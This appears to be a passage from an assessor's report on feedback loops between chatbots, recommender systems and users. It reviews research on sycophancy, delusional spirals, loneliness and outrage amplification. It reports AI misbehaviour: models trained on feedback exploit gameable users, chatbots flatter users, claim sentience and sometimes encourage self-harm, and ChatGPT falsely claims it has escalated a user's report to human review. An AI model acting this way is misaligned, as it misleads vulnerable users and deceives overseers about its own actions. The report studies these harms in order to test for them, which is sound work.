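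Larger models were less likely to exploit gameable users in the therapy scenario (rank correlation between size and harm: −0.84) but more likely to do so in the scenarios about risky decisions (0.81) and politics (0.72). When the researchers presented the decision-making chatbot as a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. The pattern came close to that of the therapy scenario only after they also stated users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. They concluded that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting a subtle wish for validation.

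Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark predicted this reliably only for risky decisions, and the models' replies before training were of little help in predicting it. Half of the simulated users were gameable, so the study did not retest the 2% result. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current commercial standards. The lesson for assessors is to test the model after this training, in its intended role and with the user information it will have in the real product.

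### Questions for the developer

1. Which reactions do you record, and what fraction of users provide them?
2. Do these reactions affect the reward, the choice of training conversations, the ranking of example replies or the choice of the winning version? A company that says it does not train on thumbs-up ratings may still use them in other ways.
3. What do you ask annotators to prefer? If the answer is "the more engaging reply", their judgements do not separate engagement from benefit.
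4. How does the reward model score a flattering reply against a candid one, or a goodbye against a useful question? The developer can test this with matched pairs before training the chatbot.
5. Which version was the baseline in the latest A/B test, and when did you last compare the product with a much older one?
6. Which findings can stop a launch after a good A/B result, who decides, and has this ever happened?
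7. Do you compare replies to users who seem vulnerable with replies to others who ask the same thing?
8. How long do you follow users after a launch, and which outcomes do you measure apart from use and approval?

### Why a seven-day test cannot show slow harm

A seven-day test can show that people use a new version more during its first week, but some of the increase may come from curiosity that soon fades. The increase also looks the same whether people are enjoying a story with a character or losing sleep over it, because both count as engagement.

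Harm that develops over months will mostly appear after the test has ended. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found people whose conversations with ChatGPT had affected them for weeks or months. Harm that builds up through the training loop can take even longer. Each group uses one fixed version during the test, and the group's reactions can only affect later versions. At the pace of these releases, someone who used Meta's characters for a year would use about a dozen versions.

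Rare harms are also hard to detect when comparing two versions of a chatbot, because the test needs many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean that the chatbot caused them. That would be 70 people in a group of 100,000. If a new version raised the number by a fifth, to 84, the increase would be about as large as ordinary chance variation. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 600,000 users in each group. Large companies have enough users for such a test, but they would also have to count these cases, which an A/B test that measures only engagement does not do.

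To detect harm that builds up slowly, a developer could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older version for several months and compare outcomes such as sleep, isolation and false beliefs with those of users on the newer version. The older version would need to be safe enough to keep in use.

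## Testing what happens within conversations and over weeks of use

The conversation loop can run through dozens of rounds in an evening. It is easier to study than the training loop because the transcript records both sides.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday, and asks whether it would be unfair to stop calling her. The chatbot replies that her hurt makes sense and that she has a right to set boundaries. Her next message drops the question of fairness and lists three other times her sister let her down. The conversation now describes a sister who is always at fault, so the next reply is likely to take the woman's side more firmly. If the product's memory then stores a note about a difficult relationship with her sister, the chatbot will start from that note when she asks about Christmas plans a month later.

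Users' own habits can also act as balancing feedback and slow the loop down. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users had caught ChatGPT flattering them when its answer changed with the wording of the question, or when another chatbot criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. Some then told it to be more critical. Other users, especially isolated people and those dealing with trauma, sought the affirmation for support.

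Measurements of single messages suggest that people and models make each other more sycophantic during a conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) used an automated grader to score each message for sycophancy in conversations with 505 people. The person's and the model's scores tended to rise together, although people's rose only gently. This pattern over time doesn't prove that one message caused the next. But in a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a loop of this kind was enough to mislead a perfectly rational user.

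### How context and memory change sycophancy

Researchers can isolate the effect of context by asking a model the same question with and without a user's history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) did this with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. It measured agreement sycophancy, meaning how readily the model sides with the user, and found that context often increased it.

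When the models had a memory profile of the user, agreement sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the user's past conversations raised its sycophancy by 25%. Neither made a significant difference for GPT 5.1. The models date from 2025 and 38 people is a small sample, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The differences between models are more informative, because they show that an assessor can't assume memory will affect one model as it affected another. The assessor has to run the same questions with the product's own memory switched on and off.

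A model's own earlier statements can also reinforce the feedback loop. In simulated conversations, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state their assumptions about the user at each turn. The assumptions grew more when earlier ones stayed in the conversation history. A memory feature that writes its own notes about users might have a similar effect, though this experiment did not test one.

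### Four kinds of test

A test is interactive if later messages depend on earlier replies. A fixed list of prompts is not interactive, even if people grade the answers. Interactive tests can also measure changes in the user, such as in their beliefs or the time they spend with friends. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
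|---|---|---|
| Scripted exchange | Whether a model changes its answer under a fixed series of messages | What a person would have written next |
| Simulated user | Whether reply and response can drive each other, over many repeatable conversations | Whether real people react as the simulator does |
| Real chat logs | That a pattern occurred between real people and a chatbot, sometimes over months | How common it is, and what caused it |
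| Randomised trial over weeks | The average effect on people of one version compared with another | Rare harms, and effects that take longer than the trial |

Simulated conversations cost less to run than trials, and they become much more useful once a trial has shown that a certain behaviour harms people. A developer can then count that behaviour in simulations before every release.

### Scripts and simulated users

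In one of the simplest scripted tests, called FlipFlop, researchers ask a model a question, challenge its answer once and see whether it changes its answer. But few arguments with a chatbot end after one objection. *SPINE* (2026) continues the challenges for up to 25 turns, basing each new one on the model's last reply. Spiral-Bench, a test by the independent researcher Samuel Paech, runs for 20 turns with a simulated user instructed to be open-minded, curious and suggestible. Its opening prompts include conspiracy theories, AI consciousness and signs of mania. *SPINE* and Spiral-Bench cover different risks, since a model that resists repeated objections may still go along with an admiring user.

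Every such result depends partly on the model that plays the user. *FIGS* (2026), another multi-turn test, checked this by swapping that model. The sycophancy scores hardly changed. DeepSeek failed in 38–42% of conversations, GLM in 57–64% and Gemini in 67–72%, whichever model played the user. But failures on a second score, which can penalise a detached reply to vulnerable feelings, rose steeply when a stronger model played the user.

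Agreement between simulators doesn't show that any of them resembles a person. *PRISM-X* compared simulated users with real ones and found that the simulated users were far more sycophantic from their first response and kept escalating. More importantly, the models reacted differently to them. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at the next turn, whereas with real people both sides escalated. The simulation contained balancing feedback where the real conversations contained reinforcing feedback, so an assessor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the loop corrects itself.

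Developers still need simulated users, because nobody should try to induce mania in a volunteer. They can make the results more credible by recording a few hundred ordinary conversations between real people and the model, then checking, turn by turn, that the simulated users react to the model's replies as the real people did.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Participants came through a survey advertised online, through journalists, or through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

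The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, then had a language model apply them to every message. Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

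Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either side, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic. The logs can't show which explanation is right.

Chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. They discouraged violence after 16.7% of the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. How often they encouraged violence is uncertain because the paper gives two figures, a third and 17%.

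Like the related analysis by Mehta and colleagues, this one can't show how common spirals are, because it covers only people who reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion. It also has no comparison group of ordinary users. That matters for the sycophancy figure, which includes a code for summarizing what the user has just said, something a chatbot might do for anyone. Because 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the findings may not apply to newer models.

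The automated coding also made errors. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers read every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. They did not read all the unflagged messages, so the software may also have missed some. Companies that monitor conversations with similar tools can expect the same kinds of errors, and they have too many flagged messages to read them all.

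Logs can show how an exchange develops and suggest what to test next. To follow up the finding about sentience, an experimenter could randomly assign people to a chatbot that corrects them when they call it conscious or to one that doesn't, and compare how long they stay.

### One case in detail

A single case can reveal failures that totals don't show. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

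The exchange most useful to an assessor came after Brooks realised that the story was false, when he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and later said it had submitted several critical flags that a human would look at. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat.

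Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he objected, the next reply discussed hallucinations in general terms and suggested pressing thumbs-down on bad responses.

In the DECAI model's terms, the user's response was a detailed report of harm, but the product had no working way to record it, so a correction that might have changed the system never reached anyone who could act on it. An assessor can test for the same fault in an hour by telling the chatbot about a serious problem, asking what it has done about it, and then checking with the developer whether the chatbot could have done what it says it did.

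Brooks's case shows that a conversation with ChatGPT, a product used by hundreds of millions of people, can sustain a delusion for weeks. One case can't establish how often this happens, and nobody knows what Brooks would have believed without ChatGPT.

### A three-week trial of sycophantic advice

Extreme cases provide little evidence of how sycophancy affects everyone else. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five studies covering 3,075 American adults and 12,766 conversations. The studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans in advance. Lujain Ibrahim, who led the work, was also the lead author of the DECAI paper.

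All the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic one affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining validating language. Some studies added a challenging chatbot that questioned users' views. The main comparison was between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, which separates the effect of affirmation from that of contradiction.

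In the first study, 228 people said what kind of support they wanted with a personal problem. They valued emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information equally from both. The next two examined the effects of one conversation, and the fourth followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

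| Study | Outcome | Sycophantic group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation (391 people) | Emotional support from the AI | Higher | 0.54 |
| | Support for self-esteem from the AI | Higher | 0.73 |
| | Useful information from the AI | No significant difference | 0.07 |
| One conversation (592 people) | Effort expected to be understood by a friend, partner or relative | Higher | 0.18 |
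| | Feeling of having talked about the problem enough | Higher | 0.26 |
| Three weeks (1,364 people) | Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | Higher | 0.19 |
| | Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | Lower | 0.20 |
| | Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.2 is small. The averages were 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would report higher satisfaction about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects of this size could matter across hundreds of millions of users, which is true if the effects last.

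In the three-week study, researchers randomly assigned people to one of the three chatbots or to a control group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns about subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction, which fits the idea that people had begun to judge their friends against the chatbot. But the researchers did not randomise how understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the fall itself.

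Another possible explanation is that the chatbot turned users against the people they complained about. A separate study of 1,099 people found no sign of this after one conversation. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less.

The trial also gives some evidence on whether the effect grows with each round. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions and their instructions never changed, so anything that built up from one session to the next had to build up in the person. One measure, how understood people felt by the AI, rose over the sessions, and it rose faster in the sycophantic group. The shift in whom they would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, while their mood after sessions and their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. This looks more like an effect that levels off quickly than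 one that keeps growing, at least over three weeks and with the AI's side of the loop held fixed. A product with memory could behave differently.

In the fifth study, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that used these preferences to choose between versions would select the one that left people slightly less satisfied with their friends. However, people might choose differently after a month of use.

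The trial's effects could be larger than those of ordinary use. The researchers chose subjects on which the user might be making a mistake, because affirmation matters most there, and paid people to discuss them four times a week. Satisfaction with social life was in the published plan, but as an exploratory measure. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so a trial restricted to vulnerable users might have missed that ordinary users respond too.

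An assessor who wants to repeat the trial needs about 400 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 from one measurement.

### Separating two directions of cause

More than a quarter of American adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a survey cited in *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026). Heavy users are often lonelier than others, but loneliness may be a cause of their use as well as a result. MIT researchers surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, and 12% said they had started using the apps to cope with loneliness.

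A randomised trial can still leave cause and effect unclear. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks, randomly assigning them to different versions of the chatbot. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that few of them had emotional or personal conversations, but that heavy use went with more loneliness. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation. Lonelier participants may have chosen to use it more.

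Research published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 has the same limitation. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. It also warns of a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to companions, see others less and become lonelier still. Establishing this reinforcing loop requires evidence both that isolation leads people to use companions and that using them deepens isolation. The researchers are still looking for features of these conversations that might explain the correlation.

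#### Relief now, loneliness later

AI companions probably help in the short term. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review on an app company's website, reports that in experiments one session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) focus mainly on harms in *Tool or Companion?*, but they also acknowledge short-term falls in loneliness and improvements in mood.

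The relief may not accumulate over repeated sessions. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 300 first-term students, led by Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted daily with a highly supportive AI companion, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, though nothing in this account suggests it did worse. The experiment is therefore evidence against strong claims that companions cause harm within two weeks, and also against claims that they cure loneliness.

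#### Designs that follow people over time

Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Researchers ask the same people about both several times, then check whether loneliness in one survey predicts more chatbot use in the next, and whether chatbot use predicts more loneliness. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries found both patterns. This is the best evidence so far that each increases the other, but something else that affects first one and then the other could produce the same results. For example, someone who loses a job might start using a chatbot in March and feel the full loneliness of unemployment by June, even if the chatbot didn't contribute to it.

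Comparing users with similar non-users removes some of these differences. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 Reddit users who mentioned Replika, a companion app. In the year after they first mentioned it, they wrote more about relationships, and their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But the matching can account only for what people had posted publicly, and many may try such an app because of a breakup they never wrote about.

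When a company updates a product for everyone at once, researchers get a natural experiment, because users' moods don't determine the timing. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such updates. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). Upset users are more likely to post, which probably inflates the rise. This is strong evidence that some people were attached to these products, but it doesn't show whether the attachment had made them lonelier.

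#### Taking the chatbot away

The most direct test is to change how much people use a chatbot and see whether their loneliness changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people face to face and spent more time socialising. Because assignment was random, participants' earlier loneliness can't explain the difference.

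For 84.4% of these people, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was productivity, not companionship. Some said that during the break they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI. So an assistant might reduce human contact even without flattering its users, just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague.

This can be consistent with the three-week trial, in which sycophancy had no effect on time spent with others, because that trial compared two chatbots. If using any chatbot displaces some human contact, both groups would have lost it equally and the comparison would not reveal the loss. To learn whether a product takes time away from relationships, an assessor needs to include a group that doesn't use it.

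Participants in the deactivation study knew they had given up AI, a weakness that is hard to avoid. Some may have expected to feel better or made a point of going out. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They may have formed lasting habits or renewed friendships, but the result also means that loneliness did not simply rise and fall with AI use.

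None of these experiments tests the opposite link, from loneliness to chatbot use. Researchers can't ethically make people lonely, but they could try to reduce loneliness by offering a random half of lonely chatbot users a regular activity with other people, then record whether their chatbot use falls. Together with a deactivation study on similar people, this would give an estimate for each link, and multiplying the two would give the loop gain. Suppose an extra hour of daily use raised loneliness by 0.1 points on some scale, and each extra point of loneliness led to two more hours of daily use. The gain would be 0.2, so a habit that began with one extra hour a day would grow but settle at an hour and a quarter.

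## Tracing harm from individual users to society

A feedback loop that levels off in each user can still harm society, because its effects can add up across millions of people or reach people who have never used the product. If a woman takes a chatbot's advice to stop calling her sister, the sister loses contact too. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic replies can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The study of 1,099 people described earlier found no increase in blame after one such conversation, so the evidence is mixed even on whether harm spreads from a user to a relative.

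Harm can spread by at least five routes, and each needs its own evidence.

| Route | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small effects add up | Millions of users each become slightly lonelier | The effect across all kinds of users, including how it varies, compared with people who don't use the product |
| Popularity rankings attract attention | A post rises because people click on it, so more people click | The same items in several separate groups, with and without the ranking |
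| Creators adapt to what the system rewards | Publishers write angrier headlines after a ranking change | What the same creators posted before and after, there and elsewhere |
| Users learn from one another | People copy the tone that earns likes | How people's posts change when researchers vary the likes they get or the posts they see |
| Institutions act on the output | Police visit people with high risk scores | Who saw the output, what they did, and whether the results returned to the system |

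### Six patterns of feedback

*Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) names six patterns that recur when people and algorithms react to each other.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Personalised output makes people's behaviour more like their past behaviour | Teenagers of colour search for people who look like them and get stereotypes |
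| Herding | People flock to what is already popular | Crowds join online harassment |
| Suppressing | The system hides opportunities or views | Advertising systems show fewer job adverts to women and people of colour |
| Clustering | The system groups strangers who behave alike | Hate groups grow, but patients with the same illness also find each other |
| Dividing | Groups become more separate and more hostile | Political opponents understand each other less |
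| Optimizing | The system steers people towards behaviour that benefits someone else | Uber nudges drivers to take fewer breaks |

These names describe outcomes. Matias and Wright acknowledge that nobody fully understands how the patterns arise, so an assessor who recognises a pattern still has to find its cause.

The main example of herding is from Reddit, a discussion site where users' votes help decide which posts others see. In 2014, intimate photographs stolen from the actor Jennifer Lawrence circulated there. As people clicked and voted for them, Reddit's algorithms showed them to more people, who clicked and voted in turn. Reddit made enough money from the episode to run its servers for a month. A test for unequal treatment would miss the main problem, since society would be no better off if Reddit spread stolen pictures of men just as widely.

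Gossip sites and file-sharing servers also distributed the photographs, so we can't tell from this case how many views the ranking added. The MusicLab experiment described earlier avoids this problem because it gave several separate groups the same songs. Lerman notes that a song's quality, as measured in a group that saw no popularity ranking, was a poor guide to its success in the other groups. This is good evidence that a ranking can make a song popular, at least among unfamiliar songs.

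Herding can also help people. In the summer of 2020, social media algorithms promoted posts from the Black Lives Matter movement, journalists increased their coverage of the protests, and more people joined them and posted about them.

### Checking the case of Chicago's police list

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to identify people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Matias and Wright describe a reinforcing loop in which police contact raised a person's priority on the list, and the higher priority led to more police contact. Later findings support only parts of this account.

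*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the list, which contained 426 people. Scores depended on how often someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with that person's other associates. The study compared people on the list with a matched group of similar people who were not on it. Over the following year, those on the list were 39% more likely to have recorded contact with the police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the second figure is based on only nine people on the list and five in the matched group. Being on the list made no significant difference to their chances of being arrested overall, or of being shot or killed.

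So the list probably led to more police contact. But contact could feed back into the scores only if it led to arrests, and the evidence for that is weak. Saunders and colleagues think some officers may have used the list to look for suspects after a shooting, which would explain the extra arrests without any increase in violence.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that later versions of the models counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction, so an acquittal would not lower a person's score. But the police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so new arrests could not raise them during that period.

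Other institutions could see the scores even while the scores were not changing. Officers had been mentioning them in arrest reports since 2015, and the police shared them with the sheriff's office without guidelines on how to use them. Prosecutors sometimes received them too. Some people whom the police visited because of their score may have faced harsher charges if they were arrested again. An assessor who looked only for rising scores would have missed this spread to other institutions. The police abandoned the scores in November 2019.

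*Patrolling the Future* (Jiao, 2020), an undergraduate thesis, compared people with earlier arrests who lived within a mile of the boundary of one police district. Inside the district, officers had begun visiting people on the list at home. Residents there were about twice as likely as those just outside to be arrested and then found not guilty of every charge, a difference of 8.7 percentage points. If the visits caused this difference, the programme led to many arrests of innocent people, but the visits seem too few to explain it among thousands of residents. Saunders and colleagues report that officers visited less than 5% of the people on the list, or about 20 people. Something else about policing probably differed across the boundary.

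Matias and Wright's best-known example from Chicago appears to involve the police department's gang database rather than the risk model. They write that the police added Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez to the list after he was injured in a drive-by shooting, and that immigration agents then arrested him in March 2017. According to Injustice Watch, the agents relied on the gang database. Officers had entered him as a gang member after stopping him in June 2015, and as a member of a rival gang in November 2016, both before the shooting. The police later admitted they could not verify that he was in any gang. The risk model also gave no score to victims who had never been arrested, and Matias and Wright write that his only previous encounters with the police were random stops.

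His case is still strong evidence that an error can spread from one institution to another and do serious harm, but it doesn't show that an adaptive algorithm was involved, because an ordinary database could have had the same effect.

### How rewards change what people post

A ranking system also influences what people create. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. The effect was small. If outrage brought someone twice their usual likes and shares, they expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day.

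Something in the news could have increased both the outrage and the likes, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people in total. Participants chose what to post in a simulated network, and rewarding outrage made them choose it more often. People also adapted to what was normal around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes and shares had less influence on whether users expressed it. Removing like counts might do little in these networks because users can still copy the tone of the posts they see.

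These results concern what people express, which may differ from what they feel, and readers can't see the difference. In a later study, Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they posted, and found that readers judged them to be more outraged than they had reported. Someone who posts angrily to get likes may therefore lead readers to overestimate how angry their opponents are.

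#### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Professional creators can adapt faster because they track their results. In January 2018, Facebook said it would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation citing internal documents, reports that the new formula gave one point for a like, five for a reaction such as an angry face, and 30 for a substantial comment. A post that started an argument could therefore score higher than one that people simply enjoyed.

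Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that divisive posts were doing unusually well and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they had become more negative. One party in Poland estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the new ranking.

These accounts are valuable because the people who made the posts explained why they had changed them. But the accounts are self-serving, since a party that runs negative campaigns has a reason to blame an algorithm. A better test would compare what the same parties posted on Facebook and on other platforms before and after January 2018. Another study would be needed to show whether the posts affected voters.

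As noted earlier, an A/B test of individual users would miss most of this route, because creators' angrier posts reach both groups.

### When people and AI learn from each other

Generative AI may also spread harm from individual users to society, because it learns from many people and its output reaches many others. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.

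The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. They then asked new participants to judge each set of faces, see the AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, became more biased over time. The share of "sad" answers was 49.9% before participants used the AI, 56.3% on average while they used it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. When people learned from other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow significantly.

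The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When it is hard to tell which answer is right, a model can reduce its errors by guessing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". The model then answered "sad" every time. When the labels were accurate apart from the same three-point bias, the model did not exaggerate it.

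Believing that the answers came from an AI also made people more biased. They became less biased when the researchers told them the AI was another person, and more biased when told that human answers came from an AI.

The original group leaned about 3 points towards "sad", and the last group about 6 points on average, so one pass through the model roughly doubled the bias. But nobody retrained the model on the last group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether a second pass would have doubled it again. The original group's bias also fell from almost 7 points in the first block of trials to about 2, which suggests balancing feedback.

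In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated this by 25 points raised people's estimates by only 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking users whether a product has influenced them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

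Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted White men. Afterwards, participants more often chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. This experiment used the output of a real product, but it tested only the AI's effect on people, which is one half of the feedback loop.

#### The lock-in hypothesis

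*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this process could fix a whole society's beliefs in place. Language models learn people's beliefs from their writing and repeat them to users, who write down what they have absorbed. The next models learn from that writing. Opinions become less diverse with each round, and false beliefs may become harder to dislodge.

The researchers simulated this process using language models to play the people. They also analysed WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations, and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after OpenAI released new GPT versions.

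The drops fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users, or people may use it for different tasks. A sudden drop could show that a new model changes what people write, but the model can't have learned from messages written after its release, so showing the full loop would require studying several generations of models. Researchers would also have to measure beliefs outside the chats, since people can ask a chatbot similar questions and still disagree about politics or religion.

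### How a small shift can enlarge an extreme group

Small average effects can matter a great deal if harm begins at a threshold. Suppose 10 million people use a product, and their scores on an isolation scale follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the product then raises everyone's score by 2 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. That is about the size of the fall in social satisfaction in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots.

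| Danger threshold | People above it before | People above it after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 227,500 | 359,300 | 58% |
| 80 | 13,500 | 25,600 | 89% |
| 90 | 317 | 723 | 128% |

The average rises by only 4%, but the group above 70 grows by more than half. With a higher threshold, the percentage increase is larger but the group is smaller.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone shifts equally. Suppose the average still rises to 52, but the standard deviation falls to 9 because the most isolated people benefit from the product. The threshold of 70 is still two standard deviations above the average, so the group above it does not grow. Now suppose the average stays at 50 and the standard deviation rises to 11, because some people become less isolated and others more. The group above 70 grows by about 52%, but a study that reported only averages would miss this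 increase.

*How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a policy report from CFG, argues that much of the research on social media and mental health has this weakness. But a small average effect is not itself evidence that some users suffer serious harm.

The calculation matters most when something changes at the threshold, for example if people above it tend to stop going to work. If harm instead rises smoothly with isolation, the 131,800 people who newly exceed 70 are each only slightly worse off, because they have moved by just 2 points, like everyone else.

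### From harmed individuals to a harmed society

Even good evidence about individuals doesn't show what happens to a society. CFG argues that systems which shape how millions of people think and feel will reduce society's collective ability to think and feel independently. This could be true, but it needs separate evidence, because several things can prevent effects on individuals from adding up to an effect on society.

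Effects in different groups may cancel out. In the video experiments described earlier, slanted recommendations made liberals' viewing 6 points more liberal and conservatives' viewing 12 points less liberal. With equal numbers of each, the average would move by only 3 points, while the gap between the groups would grow by 18. Whether that counts as a social effect depends on the harm being studied, since the average matters for an election result and the gap matters for polarisation.

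Other people and institutions may also counteract the effect. Friends notice when someone withdraws, journalists check rumours, and courts acquit innocent people. An assessor has to check whether these corrections work. In Chicago, acquittals had no effect on the risk scores, so police could visit people again even after a court had acquitted them.

Some trends began before the system that people blame for them. Matias and Wright point out that polarisation and racial resentment in the United States are older than social media algorithms, and that politicians and media companies profit from both. Feedback could still have made both worse, but a rising trend doesn't show that it did.

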